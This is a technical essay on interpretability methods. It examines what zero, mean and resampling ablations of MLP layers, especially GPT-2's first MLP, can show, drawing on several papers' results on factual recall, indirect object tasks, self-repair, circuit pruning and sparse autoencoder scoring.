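The broadest evidence comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), which zero-ablated entire blocks, attention and MLP together, at every position in four sizes of GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The tests used a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. Most blocks were dispensable. Across deletions and swaps of neighbouring blocks, the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy.

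The first block was an exception. Deleting it was "catastrophic for model performance", and the models' predictions had very high entropy, which means they spread probability over many tokens. The maximum entropy, with all of GPT-2's tokens equally likely, is 10.8 nats.

High entropy is more consistent with lost information than with specific false information. If the zeros had made every position look like the same wrong word, we might expect confident, repetitive predictions. But contradictory inputs could also produce flat predictions, so we can't decide between these explanations from the entropy alone.

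Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. They argue this most strongly for Pythia, whose first MLP depends on the current token alone. They also write that deleting the layer leaves the rest of the network without access to the immediate context and throws it off-distribution. Deleting the layer can't distinguish between these explanations.

The deletion also cannot separate MLP0's effect from that of the first attention layer. In the first few layers, attention outputs have larger norms than MLP outputs, so the deletion removes a large attention output along with MLP0's. Measuring MLP0's share of the effect would require zeroing its output alone on the same text.

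However, performance also collapsed when Lad and colleagues ran the second block before the first without zeroing anything, so this kind of failure doesn't require a missing vector. The second block received the raw embeddings without MLP0's output, and MLP0 received a stream that the second block had already changed, so either change could have caused the collapse.

Ablating a few neurons instead of a whole layer can test for a more specific role. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, studied how GPT-2 small tracks syntactic number (whether a noun is singular or plural). A prompt such as "the keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. They searched each attention layer and MLP for a small set of neurons whose combined output separates singular subjects from plural ones.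 They then disabled those neurons and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb.

The largest drop came from disabling the neurons Lepori and colleagues had found in layer 6's attention. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons there did no harm, so the loss was specific to the neurons they had found. The same pattern held for pronouns such as "themselves". No set of neurons in MLP0 had as large an effect as the set in layer 6's attention. This is consistent with early layers representing "keys" as a plural noun and a later attention layer connecting it to the verb. But Lepori and colleagues disabled only part of each layer, so their result doesn't show what would happen to agreement if the whole of MLP0 were missing.

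### What each replacement does to a token's identity

To compare these results, it helps to split MLP0's output further than into an average and a variation. At one occurrence of token $t$, write

$$m = \bar m + u_t + c$$

As before, $\bar m$ is the average output over ordinary text. The vector $u_t$ is the average output for token $t$ minus $\bar m$. The remainder, $c$, comes from this occurrence's position and neighbouring words. If MLP0 writes an extended token embedding, most of the variation should be in $u_t$, and the replacements then treat the token's identity very differently.

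| Replacement | MLP0's output becomes | Identity it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | None |
| General mean | $\bar m$ | The same for every token |
| Average within a template | $\bar m$ plus the average $u$ and $c$ at that position | "Some name" at a name, the token's own at a fixed word |
| Resample | $\bar m + u_{t'} + c'$ | That of token $t'$ in the other prompt |
| Same-token average | $\bar m + u_t$ | The token's own |

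Under zero ablation, the original embedding of "Mary" remains in the residual stream and could still identify the token. But $\bar m$ is missing too, so LayerNorm rescales what remains and the later layers receive an unfamiliar input. They may then be unable to use the embedding properly.

Replacing MLP0's output with a general mean keeps $\bar m$ and avoids that problem, but it gives "Mary", "John" and "store" the same MLP0 output. The mean also isn't quite neutral between tokens. Common tokens such as "the" and the comma dominate an average over ordinary text, so $\bar m$ may resemble their outputs more than those of rare words.

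Resampling supplies a specific token identity, usually the wrong one, which conflicts with the original embedding. In Nanda's swap at the repeated name, the later layers seemed to use mostly the identity from MLP0.

The last row isolates the context. To compute the same-token average, a researcher runs the intact model over a large sample of text, groups MLP0's outputs by token and averages each group, which gives about 50,000 vectors. During the ablation, every position receives the vector for its own token, which keeps the token's identity and removes only $c$.

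Suppose, using invented figures, that replacing MLP0's output with its general mean raised the loss by 3.0, and replacing it with the average for the same token raised the loss by 0.2. Nearly all of the damage from mean ablation would then come from losing token identity rather than context. If the second figure were 2.5 instead, MLP0's main contribution would be its use of context, and "extended token embedding" would describe it poorly.

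The sample has to be large, because an average over two or three occurrences of a rare token still contains much of their context. It's also best to leave out the first position, where the residual stream is unusual. Li and Janson's proof doesn't cover this method, because the replacement depends on the token. A low score would show that the context-dependent part of MLP0's output matters little, but MLP0 could still be indispensable.

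The extended embedding of McDougall and colleagues is similar to the same-token average, but it skips the first attention layer and the position vector, which gives MLP0 an input it never receives in a normal run. The same-token average uses outputs from normal runs, so it includes whatever attention and position typically add for that token.

On the indirect object task, this replacement could separate the two kinds of information that Wang and colleagues' averages remove. At the second "Mary", it would keep the name but remove any information in MLP0's output that the name is a repeat. If the logit difference stayed near 3.56, the reversal would be due mainly to the loss of information about which name appears.

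### Changing only the last position in factual recall

*Beyond Importance*, the paper that compares "content" with "substrate", intervened only at the last position, just before the answer. Most of the results below come from 500 pairs of prompts based on CounterFact, a set of factual statements with true and false endings. For example, GPT-2 small's top answer to "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" is "Yahoo". Replacing MLP0's output at "by" with its output at the end of "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" down to 95th place.

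If MLP0 writes an extended embedding, this intervention gave later layers the identity of "in" where the prompt had "by". It left all earlier positions, including the company name, unchanged.

The paper's score is the average squared change in the logit difference divided by twice its variance, so a score of 0.170 corresponds to a typical change of 0.58 standard deviations.

| Replacement for MLP0's output at the last position | Score | Typical change, in standard deviations |
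|---|---|---|
| Output from an indirect object prompt | 0.196 | 0.63 |
| Output from another factual prompt | 0.170 | 0.58 |
| Mean | 0.103 | 0.45 |
| Random noise | 0.101 | 0.45 |
| Zero | about 0.078 | 0.39 |

The paper gives the zero-ablation score indirectly, as 0.092 less than the swap score. The figures for noise and for indirect object prompts come from a separate run in which the ordinary swap scored 0.181.

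Zero ablation did the least damage, contrary to both the usual expectation and the linear formula. But the 95% confidence interval for mean ablation's score runs from 0.078 to 0.132, so the difference may be partly noise. Under the linear formula, mean ablation should score half as much as the swap, or 0.085, and zero ablation should score the same if the constant part has no effect on the logit difference. All the figures are reasonably close to those predictions. These results are therefore only weak evidence that zero ablation does less damage than mean ablation, but they clearly don't show that it does much more.

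Zeroing is mild here, likely for two reasons. First, the ablation affects only one position, where the original embedding of "by" remains available, and every earlier token keeps its normal MLP0 output. Second, the logit difference between the right and wrong answers misses some kinds of damage. If zeroing makes the model predict a comma instead of a company, both logits may fall together, leaving the difference unchanged. Lad and colleagues' measures, such as entropy, would detect that change.

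A random noise vector is surely less natural than a real MLP0 output, but it did only about half as much damage as the swap. Although a different amount of noise would give a different score, the harm from swapping seems to come mainly from supplying the wrong identity, which Li and Janson would call spoofing, rather than from unfamiliarity.

The paper instead concludes that MLP0 carries the "relation frame", such as whether a prompt is about ownership or citizenship. To test this, the experiment varied the subject and the relation separately, with 141 prompt pairs in each condition. The swap scored 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both. Keeping the same subject lowered the score only to 0.172, but keeping the same relation lowered it to 0.081.

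The extended embedding explains this pattern more simply. The last word of a prompt depends heavily on its relation and hardly on its subject. In the paper's examples, "X is a citizen of" ends in "of" and "X performs" ends in "performs". Keeping the relation often keeps the last word, so the swap inserts the same word identity that was already there. The researchers could decide between the two explanations by comparing pairs that share a last word but not a relation with pairs that share a relation but not a last word.

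The swap score also varies widely between relations. It was 0.93 for ownership, 0.57 for occupation and 0.35 for musical or other genre, but 0.10 or less for half of the 22 relations with enough prompts to measure. So for many facts, the wrong MLP0 output at the last position has fairly little effect.

Where the swap does matter, MLP0's output does harm mainly through how later layers respond to it, and much less by adding directly to the logits. We'd expect this of a vector that identifies an input token. When the researchers repeated the swap while holding the late attention layers and MLPs to their normal outputs at that position, 82% of the squared change in the logit difference disappeared. Holding the late MLPs accounted for most of this recovery.

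The paper ranks MLP0 under zero ablation ninth among the 24 attention layers and MLPs in one passage and first in another. This may be because the paper also ranks layers by the average fall in the logit difference, where gains and losses cancel. If zeroing a layer adds 2 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the rest, the average change is 0 but the average squared change is 4. The scores are a safer guide than either rank.

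### When every prompt ends in the same word

On the indirect object task, the order reverses: zeroing MLP0 does more damage than the swap, which scores 0.122 lower. *Beyond Importance* interprets this as a change in MLP0's role, from transporting content in factual recall to acting as a deletion-sensitive substrate in this task.

But the swap is different on this task because all 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates put "to" immediately before the answer. Swapping MLP0's output at the last position therefore replaces one "to" with another and changes only the context part, $c$, while zeroing also removes the identity of "to". MLP0 could perform the same function on both tasks and still produce opposite signs.

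The paper doesn't list its indirect object prompts, so the shared last word is inferred from the templates it cites. Three of the paper's results support the idea.

- In its example from this task, swapping MLP0's output leaves the answer largely intact.
- When the researchers inserted outputs from indirect object prompts into factual prompts, the score was 0.196, at least as high as for an ordinary swap. The vector for "to" is therefore quite capable of disrupting a prediction when it replaces the vector for a different word.
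- In factual recall, where keeping the relation often keeps the last word, doing so lowered the swap score to 0.081. That is close to the 0.078 for zero ablation, although the two figures come from different sets of prompts.

The scores for zeroing aren't comparable across the two tasks, because each score is relative to the variance of the intact model's logit differences on its own task. The same change in logits affects the score more when that variance is smaller.

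If the damage depends on which token's identity is lost, that would also explain why two experiments on the same task and the same MLP gave such different results. Wang and colleagues' averages keep the identity of the final "to" but erase the names, and the answer reverses. The swap in *Beyond Importance* keeps the names and replaces "to" with another "to", and little changes.

The paper's third task is induction, in which the model has to continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. In one example, the intact model gives the right answer, "refining", a probability of 0.81. Swapping MLP0's output at the last position moved "refining" from first place to 3,408th. The new top five included "Concept" and "Michigan", both from the other prompt.

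An extended embedding could cause this kind of failure. To continue a repeated pattern, the model has to find where the current token occurred before, and McDougall and colleagues found that heads which detect repeated words match tokens well by their extended embeddings. If MLP0 supplies the wrong token's identity, those heads look for that token instead. The intruding words could only have come from the inserted vector, because nothing else in the run depended on the other prompt.

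The researchers exclude this case because its score exceeds 1, which they treat as a sign that the intervention took the model off-distribution. But a score can also exceed 1 because the intervention erased the answer. If the logit difference averages 10 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 2, an intervention that sets every difference to zero has a score of 104/8, or 13, however natural the inserted activation is. This case may still be off-distribution, but we can't infer that from its score.

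*Beyond Importance* ran the same comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer 28-layer model, and found the same pattern in the first MLP. On factual recall, swapping that MLP's output scored 5.37 times as high as zeroing it, further above the linear limit of 2 than GPT-2 small's ratio of 2.31. But the difference between the swap and zeroing scores was modest, and a ratio of small scores can be unstable. Unlike in GPT-2 small, the largest swap score was in the first attention layer, where zeroing did much more damage than swapping.

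### General need and task-specific role

A high ablation score for MLP0 could mean that the model needs MLP0 for nearly everything, that MLP0 does something specific to the task, or that the ablation exaggerates its role.

There is good evidence that the model generally needs MLP0. Mean-ablating it reversed the answer on the indirect object task and removed 63% to 96% of the model's preference on three sequence tasks. All four tasks depend on particular words in the prompt. Lad and colleagues found the same pattern across a million tokens of ordinary text, though they tested only the first block as a whole. The need also varies by position. In factual recall, replacing MLP0's output at the last token often changed little.

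There is much less evidence that MLP0 does anything specific to a task. If it did, removing it should do more damage than losing the words' identities would, and none of these ablations measures that extra damage. The best candidate for a task-specific role is the relation frame in factual recall, but the last word of the prompt is a simpler explanation. By contrast, the logit lens links MLP9 to a particular step of sequence continuation, and Lepori and colleagues' random controls link particular neurons to agreement. MLP0 may also pass on the signal that a name is repeated, but Wang and colleagues' averaging removes that signal along with the name.

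In another test, *Beyond Importance* kept only MLP0 and layer 9's attention and zeroed the other 22 attention and MLP layers. On factual recall, this preserved 78.5% of the logit difference. The model still chose the right answer over the wrong one 70.0% of the time, compared with 91.2% when intact and 50% by chance. Keeping instead the two layers that ranked highest under zero ablation preserved only 26.4% of the logit difference. This suggests that MLP0 supplies something useful at the last position, but knowing the prompt's last word would help with almost any prediction.

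The paper treats zeroing the 22 layers as equivalent to pruning them, which would remove 62.6% of the model's parameters. However, the experiment zeroed those layers only at the last position. Every earlier token still went through all 12 blocks, and attention in layer 9 could use the results. A model without those 22 layers would have to process the whole prompt with MLP0 and one attention layer, and could perform far worse.

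Whether zeroing exaggerates MLP0's role depends on what it is compared with. Li and Janson prove that zero ablation makes a component look at least as important as replacing its output with the best constant does, but their proof doesn't show how large the difference is for this layer. At the last position of factual prompts, zeroing MLP0's output did no more damage than replacing it with its mean, and less than half as much as swapping in the output from another prompt. On the indirect object task, zeroing did more damage than a swap, but that swap probably preserved the identity of the final word.

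Zeroing MLP0 at every position is a much harsher test, because the original embeddings are then the main source of token identity and every later layer also has to work without $\bar m$. Mean ablation also does damage, so a high score from zeroing would not be purely an artifact of the zeros. Measuring the size of that artifact would require zeroing and mean-ablating MLP0 on the same text, at the same positions and with the same metric.

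## What a zero ablation of an MLP can establish

Zero-ablating an MLP measures exactly how well the model performs when that layer adds nothing to the residual stream. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the later layers never received a zeroed output in training, because their response to it is part of the result. The drop in performance is not, in general, a reliable measure of how much information the layer supplied, though it can still support some conclusions about that, mainly when the drop is small.

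### The case for zero

In pruning, zero ablation directly predicts how the model will perform once an MLP is removed, because a model with a zeroed MLP gives the same predictions as a model without that MLP. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* makes this point and mentions an earlier suggestion that zero ablation is the gold standard for interpretability research. If an engineer replaces the MLP with a bias equal to its average output, mean ablation gives the right prediction instead. The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less for a model trained with randomly skipped layers, because skipped layers already output zero during training.

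Zero ablation also needs no reference dataset, so two researchers who zero the same MLP at the same positions make the same intervention. If they used mean ablation, they may insert quite different vectors, depending on the datasets they average over. A good reference dataset is easy to build for templated prompts like the one about Mary and John, but much harder for long, free-form text.

*Thinking Sparks!* reports this difficulty with attention heads in models trained to reason through maths problems. Solutions vary in length, subject and stage of reasoning, so position 400 might fall in the middle of some algebra in one solution and in the final check of another. A head's average output at that position represents neither well. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers mean-ablated two sets of five heads, using problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).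 The heads in one set seemed to matter only after reasoning training, and those in the other only in the base model. Ablating either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation barely separated the two sets, the researchers used zero ablation for their main experiments.

That is a weak reason to prefer zero ablation. Mean-ablating either set lowered the score by about ten points, so the mean ablation clearly did something, and the two sets may matter about equally. Zero ablation did separate similar groups in the main AMC results, but awkwardly, removing the base-model heads lowered the score more than removing the reasoning heads. The score fell from 66.2 to 53.0 without the base-model heads and to 59.0 without the reasoning heads. On a harder competition with 30 problems, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of one problem.

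The better defence is that the researchers wanted to know what happens when the heads stop working altogether. They accept that other replacements are often preferable for working out a mechanism, and claim only that the model needs the heads "under complete removal".

Their results show why that limit is sensible. When they zeroed a third group, the heads that the 1.5B model used for trivia questions, its scores on all four maths and science benchmarks fell to zero. The model evidently needs those heads to score on these benchmarks, but we can't conclude that they do maths, because zeroing them might have destroyed a far more general ability, such as writing coherent text. In the 7B version, zeroing the trivia heads raised the score on the 30-problem competition from 40.0 to 50.0.

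### Small scores are easier to interpret than large ones

Li and Janson's proof that no input-independent replacement beats the best constant gives a simple inequality:

$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} \le \Delta_{\text{zero}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ is the rise in loss under optimal ablation and $\Delta_{\text{zero}}$ the rise under zero ablation, on the same prompts and at the same positions. If zeroing an MLP raises the loss by 0.05, the best constant vector would raise it by at most 0.05. The model can therefore perform almost as well without the part of the layer's output that depends on the prompt. If zeroing raises the loss by 2, the best constant might raise it by 1.9 or by 0.01, so a large $\Delta_{\text{zero}}$ doesn't show whether the layer supplies a lot of information or hardly any.

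The average increase in loss can be small even when ablation has a large effect on a few prompts. If ablating an MLP raises the loss by 4 units on one prompt in a hundred and has no effect on the rest, the average increase is only 0.04. With the ordinary training loss, increases on some prompts can also cancel decreases on others. KL divergence from the intact model's predictions avoids this cancellation because it can't be negative.

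*More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026) gives examples of both kinds of score. Gemma-4-12B is a 48-layer model that turns each patch of an image into a vector and places these image tokens in the same sequence as the text. Lee asked it to locate liver lesions in CT scans, zeroed groups of MLPs at only the image tokens or only the text tokens, and measured the loss on 80 correct answers. The intact model's loss was 0.653.

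| MLPs zeroed | Tokens | Change in loss | Answers with a higher loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 19–21 | Image | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
| Layers 19–21 | Text | +0.678 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 4–6 | Image | +0.621 | 80 of 80 |
| Layers 28–30 | Image | −0.045 | 23 of 80 |
| Layers 40–42 | Image | +0.377 | 80 of 80 |
| Layer 20 alone | Image | −0.058 | 22 of 80 |

A rise of 0.044 lowers the typical probability of the correct answer by about 4%, while a rise of 0.678 roughly halves it.

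The first row is the informative one because the loss hardly changed even though the ablation removed a very large number of MLP outputs, since most of the tokens in Lee's CT prompts are image tokens. By the inequality, replacing those outputs with the best constants would have raised the loss by at most 0.044. So the model's performance on this task depended little on what those three MLPs computed about the particular image.

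The second row could mean that the MLPs supply essential information at the text tokens, or that later layers depend on a constant these MLPs always add there. The text tokens presumably include the answer, and the model makes its predictions from those positions, so a disturbance there can affect the output fairly directly. Lee didn't run the obvious control of replacing the output of each of the three MLPs with its average over text tokens. If the loss still rose by about 0.6, losing the constants could not explain most of the damage. If it rose by only 0.1, zeroing had greatly exaggerated the layers' importance.

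Scores for single layers don't add up to the score for a group. At image tokens, zeroing layer 19 alone changed the loss by +0.003, layer 20 by −0.058 and layer 21 by −0.002. These changes sum to −0.057, but zeroing all three layers together raised the loss by 0.044. A small score for a group also doesn't guarantee a small score for each member. If one MLP writes a vector and the next one cancels it, zeroing both may leave the loss unchanged, while zeroing either one alone raises it.

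The negative scores probably reflect how poorly the untuned model did the task. Fine-tuning brought its loss down to around 0.3, so the untuned model had plenty of room to improve, and a disturbance could improve its answers by luck. Lee also cautions that results from one task and an untuned model don't show that these MLPs are unused in general.

The same three MLPs had a large effect on training. Lee had singled them out because the gradients passing back through them at image tokens were unstable. Blocking those gradients during fine-tuning, without changing the forward pass, lowered the average final loss over four runs from 0.336 to 0.296. A small ablation score therefore shows only that zeroing a layer's output has little effect on the finished model's predictions, and the layer can still matter a great deal during training.

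### Compensation by later layers

A layer can also get a small score because later layers make up for its absence. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair and measure it, for attention heads, as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

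Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models when they replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text. It occurred mostly for heads in later layers. For heads in early layers, later components often added to the damage instead. Self-repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that no simple rule, such as "later layers restore 70%", fitted the data. Sometimes the model overcorrected and predicted the right token better without the head.

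Two mechanisms contribute to the repair. The final LayerNorm's rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of it. The other involves MLP neurons that normally erase part of what an earlier component wrote. If a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.4, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 1.0. A small number of neurons do most of this erasing, but different neurons do it on different prompts.

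These measurements concern attention heads, but Rushing and Nanda cite earlier work that found self-repair after the removal of whole layers on factual prompts. On the indirect object task, mean-ablating any one of the 11 MLPs after the first in GPT-2 small had little effect, while ablating all 11 reversed the model's preference. Self-repair could explain this, with the other MLPs compensating for whichever one was missing, but the damage from ablating all 11 at once may also have built up in a way that single ablations don't reveal.

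Self-repair limits what a small score means, but the inequality still holds because $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ also lets the later layers react. A small score shows that the model can perform well without the layer's information, but the layer might still be important in an ordinary run. To check, a researcher can freeze the later layers and measure the direct effect. If that is large and the total effect is small, other components are probably compensating. A researcher can also ablate the MLP together with the suspected backup. If the backup is compensating, this should do much more damage than the two separate ablations added together.

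### A large score for GPT-2's last MLP

The last MLP in GPT-2 small avoids most of this difficulty. No attention or MLP layer comes after it, so only the final LayerNorm can react to its removal. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) zeroed this layer's output on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, after sorting the tokens by how many of seven specific neurons were active. These seven neurons are active on most tokens. When all seven are inactive, an eighth, neuron 2123, is active 94.7% of the time.

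| Active neurons among the seven | Tokens | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, MLP zeroed | Change | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,351 | 5.4 | 7.7 | +43.3% | 0.36 |
| All seven | 129,358 | 39.5 | 43.5 | +10.1% | 0.10 |
| Any number | 499,224 | 32.3 | 37.7 | +16.9% | 0.16 |

The damage from ablation falls steadily as more of the seven neurons become active. Balogh concludes that the MLP contributes about four times as much to the prediction when all seven are inactive as when all seven are active.

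These figures are upper bounds on the damage from losing information, so they don't establish the ratio. Replacing the output with the best constant could raise the loss by 0.05 in the first group and 0.09 in the second, which would reverse the order. The layer might write nearly the same long vector at every token in the first group, since those tokens are mostly function words such as "a", "the" and "to", and the layer's output has an average length of 194 there, compared with 70 when all seven neurons are active. Zeroing would remove that vector and raise the perplexity, even if the vector didn't distinguish one occurrence of "the" from another.

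A control that replaces the MLP's output at each token with the average over that token's group would settle this. It keeps the vector the group shares and removes everything that varies within the group. If perplexity in the first group then rose by only 5%, most of the 43.3% would come from losing the shared vector. If it rose by about 40%, the layer would have to be supplying information specific to each token.

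An average over all tokens would be a poor substitute here. The first group makes up only 2.3% of the sample, so that average would mostly reflect the other groups and might fit this one badly. Substituting it could do considerable damage for that reason alone.

Balogh also argues that when all seven neurons are active, the MLP's contribution is noise and the model could skip the layer, because the correct token is only 0.85 times as probable with the MLP as without it. But removing the MLP at the tokens where all seven are active, about a quarter of the text, raised perplexity by 10.1%.

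Removing an MLP can raise both the average probability of the correct token and the perplexity, because perplexity penalises very low probabilities heavily. Suppose the correct tokens at two positions have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10 with the MLP, and 0.60 and 0.05 without it. Removing the MLP raises the average probability from 0.30 to 0.325 and the perplexity from 4.5 to 5.8.

Balogh's most conclusive ablation zeroed only neuron 2123, which changed perplexity by less than 0.1% in every group, including the one where the neuron is nearly always active. By the inequality, the model depends on almost nothing that this neuron alone provides. No later layer could have compensated, although other neurons in the same layer may carry the same signal. Balogh similarly concludes that the neuron reliably indicates the unusual cases but does not cause them.

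### Zero and mean in tests of whole circuits

The choice between zero and mean ablation can matter more when researchers ablate many components at once. The pruning study cited above searched GPT-2 small for the components needed for each of three tasks. Its method works backwards from the last layer, ablating one component at a time. A component stays ablated if ablating it raises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold.

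One of the tasks was to complete acronyms, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". Zero ablation could remove only about 20% of the model's non-embedding parameters before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33% and left accuracy at 100%, with just two attention heads and all 12 MLPs remaining. When MLPs could be removed as well, the resulting model was 66% smaller, with three heads and six MLPs, and was right 83.6% of the time.

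The researchers plausibly attribute this to off-distribution effects, but mean ablation has another advantage here. The prompts share a template, so the average output can preserve the information that a capital letter comes next. Some of the extra components under zero ablation may have been supplying that information. The mean-pruned model may also be less useful outside the template, since its biases come from prompts that follow it.

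Accuracy can also mislead in such a test. On the task of predicting a year later than the one in the prompt, accuracy under zero ablation jumped to 100% when the method had removed about half of the model. The researchers think this happened because a broken model that always answers "99" gets every prompt right.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. Their clearest case is a tiny transformer compiled from known instructions, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries each token's position.

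Position 3 carries the same positional information in every prompt, so resampling from another prompt leaves this information unchanged and the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing the connection destroys the information, and the model fails. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against a ground truth based on zero ablation, although the methods relied on resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues changed the ground truth to match resampling and applied all three methods to connections, each found the circuit perfectly.

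The position signal in this example shows that a constant can carry information. It is the same across prompts but varies across positions, and the model uses it. A mean computed separately at each position preserves the signal, while a mean over all positions removes it, so a researcher who replaces zeros with means still has to decide what to treat as constant. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for finding how a model decides to output a name, and mean ablation for finding how it chooses between names. However, a circuit found with zero ablation may also include components that only supply a constant.

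Their measurements on GPT-2 compared mean ablation with resampling and didn't include zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes the comparison with zero ablation directly, on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and indirect object identification. For each task, the researchers used two automatic scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to find the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They did this once for attention heads and whole MLPs, and once for individual MLP neurons.

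- Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses without the circuit than without a random set of the same size and make-up, as a fraction of its normal accuracy.
- The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's, in percentage points.

The researchers then repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means, which they computed at each position over altered versions of the task's prompts.

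| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main conclusion held. Circuits made of heads and whole MLPs matter for most tasks but are hardly specific to any one of them, while circuits made of neurons are much more specific. Accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

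Neuron circuits looked more specific under mean ablation than under zero ablation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG gap grew from 19.9 to 32.2 points. We would expect this if zeroing adds damage that all tasks share, because ablating the wrong circuit would then hurt performance more than it should. For RelP's neuron circuits in the same model, necessity fell from 0.48 to 0.39.

This agreement is good evidence for the paper's conclusions but weak evidence that zeroing gives a fair score for a single MLP. Both measures subtract the effect of one ablation from that of another, so any damage common to both cancels out. The agreement may also partly reflect how much of the model these circuits contain. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition includes 24 of the model's 26 MLPs. Replacing that many layers with anything is likely to ruin the model's performance on every task. Only two MLPs are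 outside the circuit, too few to form a random set of the same make-up, so a properly matched control can't exist for that circuit.

### The floor in sparse autoencoder scores

Zero ablation also serves as a baseline for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. To test how much an SAE preserves, a researcher can replace an MLP's output with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the model's loss. A common way to report the result is the share of loss recovered:

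$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{floor}}$ is the loss with the MLP ablated. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that gives the same loss as the ablation scores 0%.

Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 and the loss with the SAE's reconstruction is 3.2. If zeroing the MLP gives a loss of 10, the score is 6.8/7, or 97%. If replacing its output with the mean gives a loss of 5, the score is 1.8/2, or 90%. The SAE's errors are the same in both cases, but the share of loss it fails to recover is more than three times as large when mean ablation is the baseline.

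The zero floor gives an SAE credit for reproducing the layer's average output, which requires no features. SAEs usually add a learned bias to every reconstruction. If that bias equalled the mean and no features ever activated, the SAE would produce the mean every time and give a loss of 5. It would score 5/7, or 71%, against the zero floor and 0% against the mean floor, while preserving nothing about the prompt.

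A zero floor also makes scores from different layers hard to compare. Zeroing GPT-2 small's last MLP raised the loss by about 0.16 in Balogh's experiment, so an SAE there that raised the loss by 0.03 would recover about 81% of the loss. At a layer where zeroing raises the loss by 7, an SAE with the same 0.03 increase would recover 99.6%. An SAE trained on MLP0 could therefore get a high score largely because removing MLP0 does so much damage.

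The simplest remedy is to publish the separate losses, including one for mean ablation, so that readers can calculate the score against either floor. Another is to report how much of the activations' variance the SAE fails to explain. Variance is measured around the mean, so outputting a constant explains none of it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports unexplained variance for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, ranging from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. But unexplained variance doesn't measure how much the errors affect the model's predictions, so it can't replace the losses.
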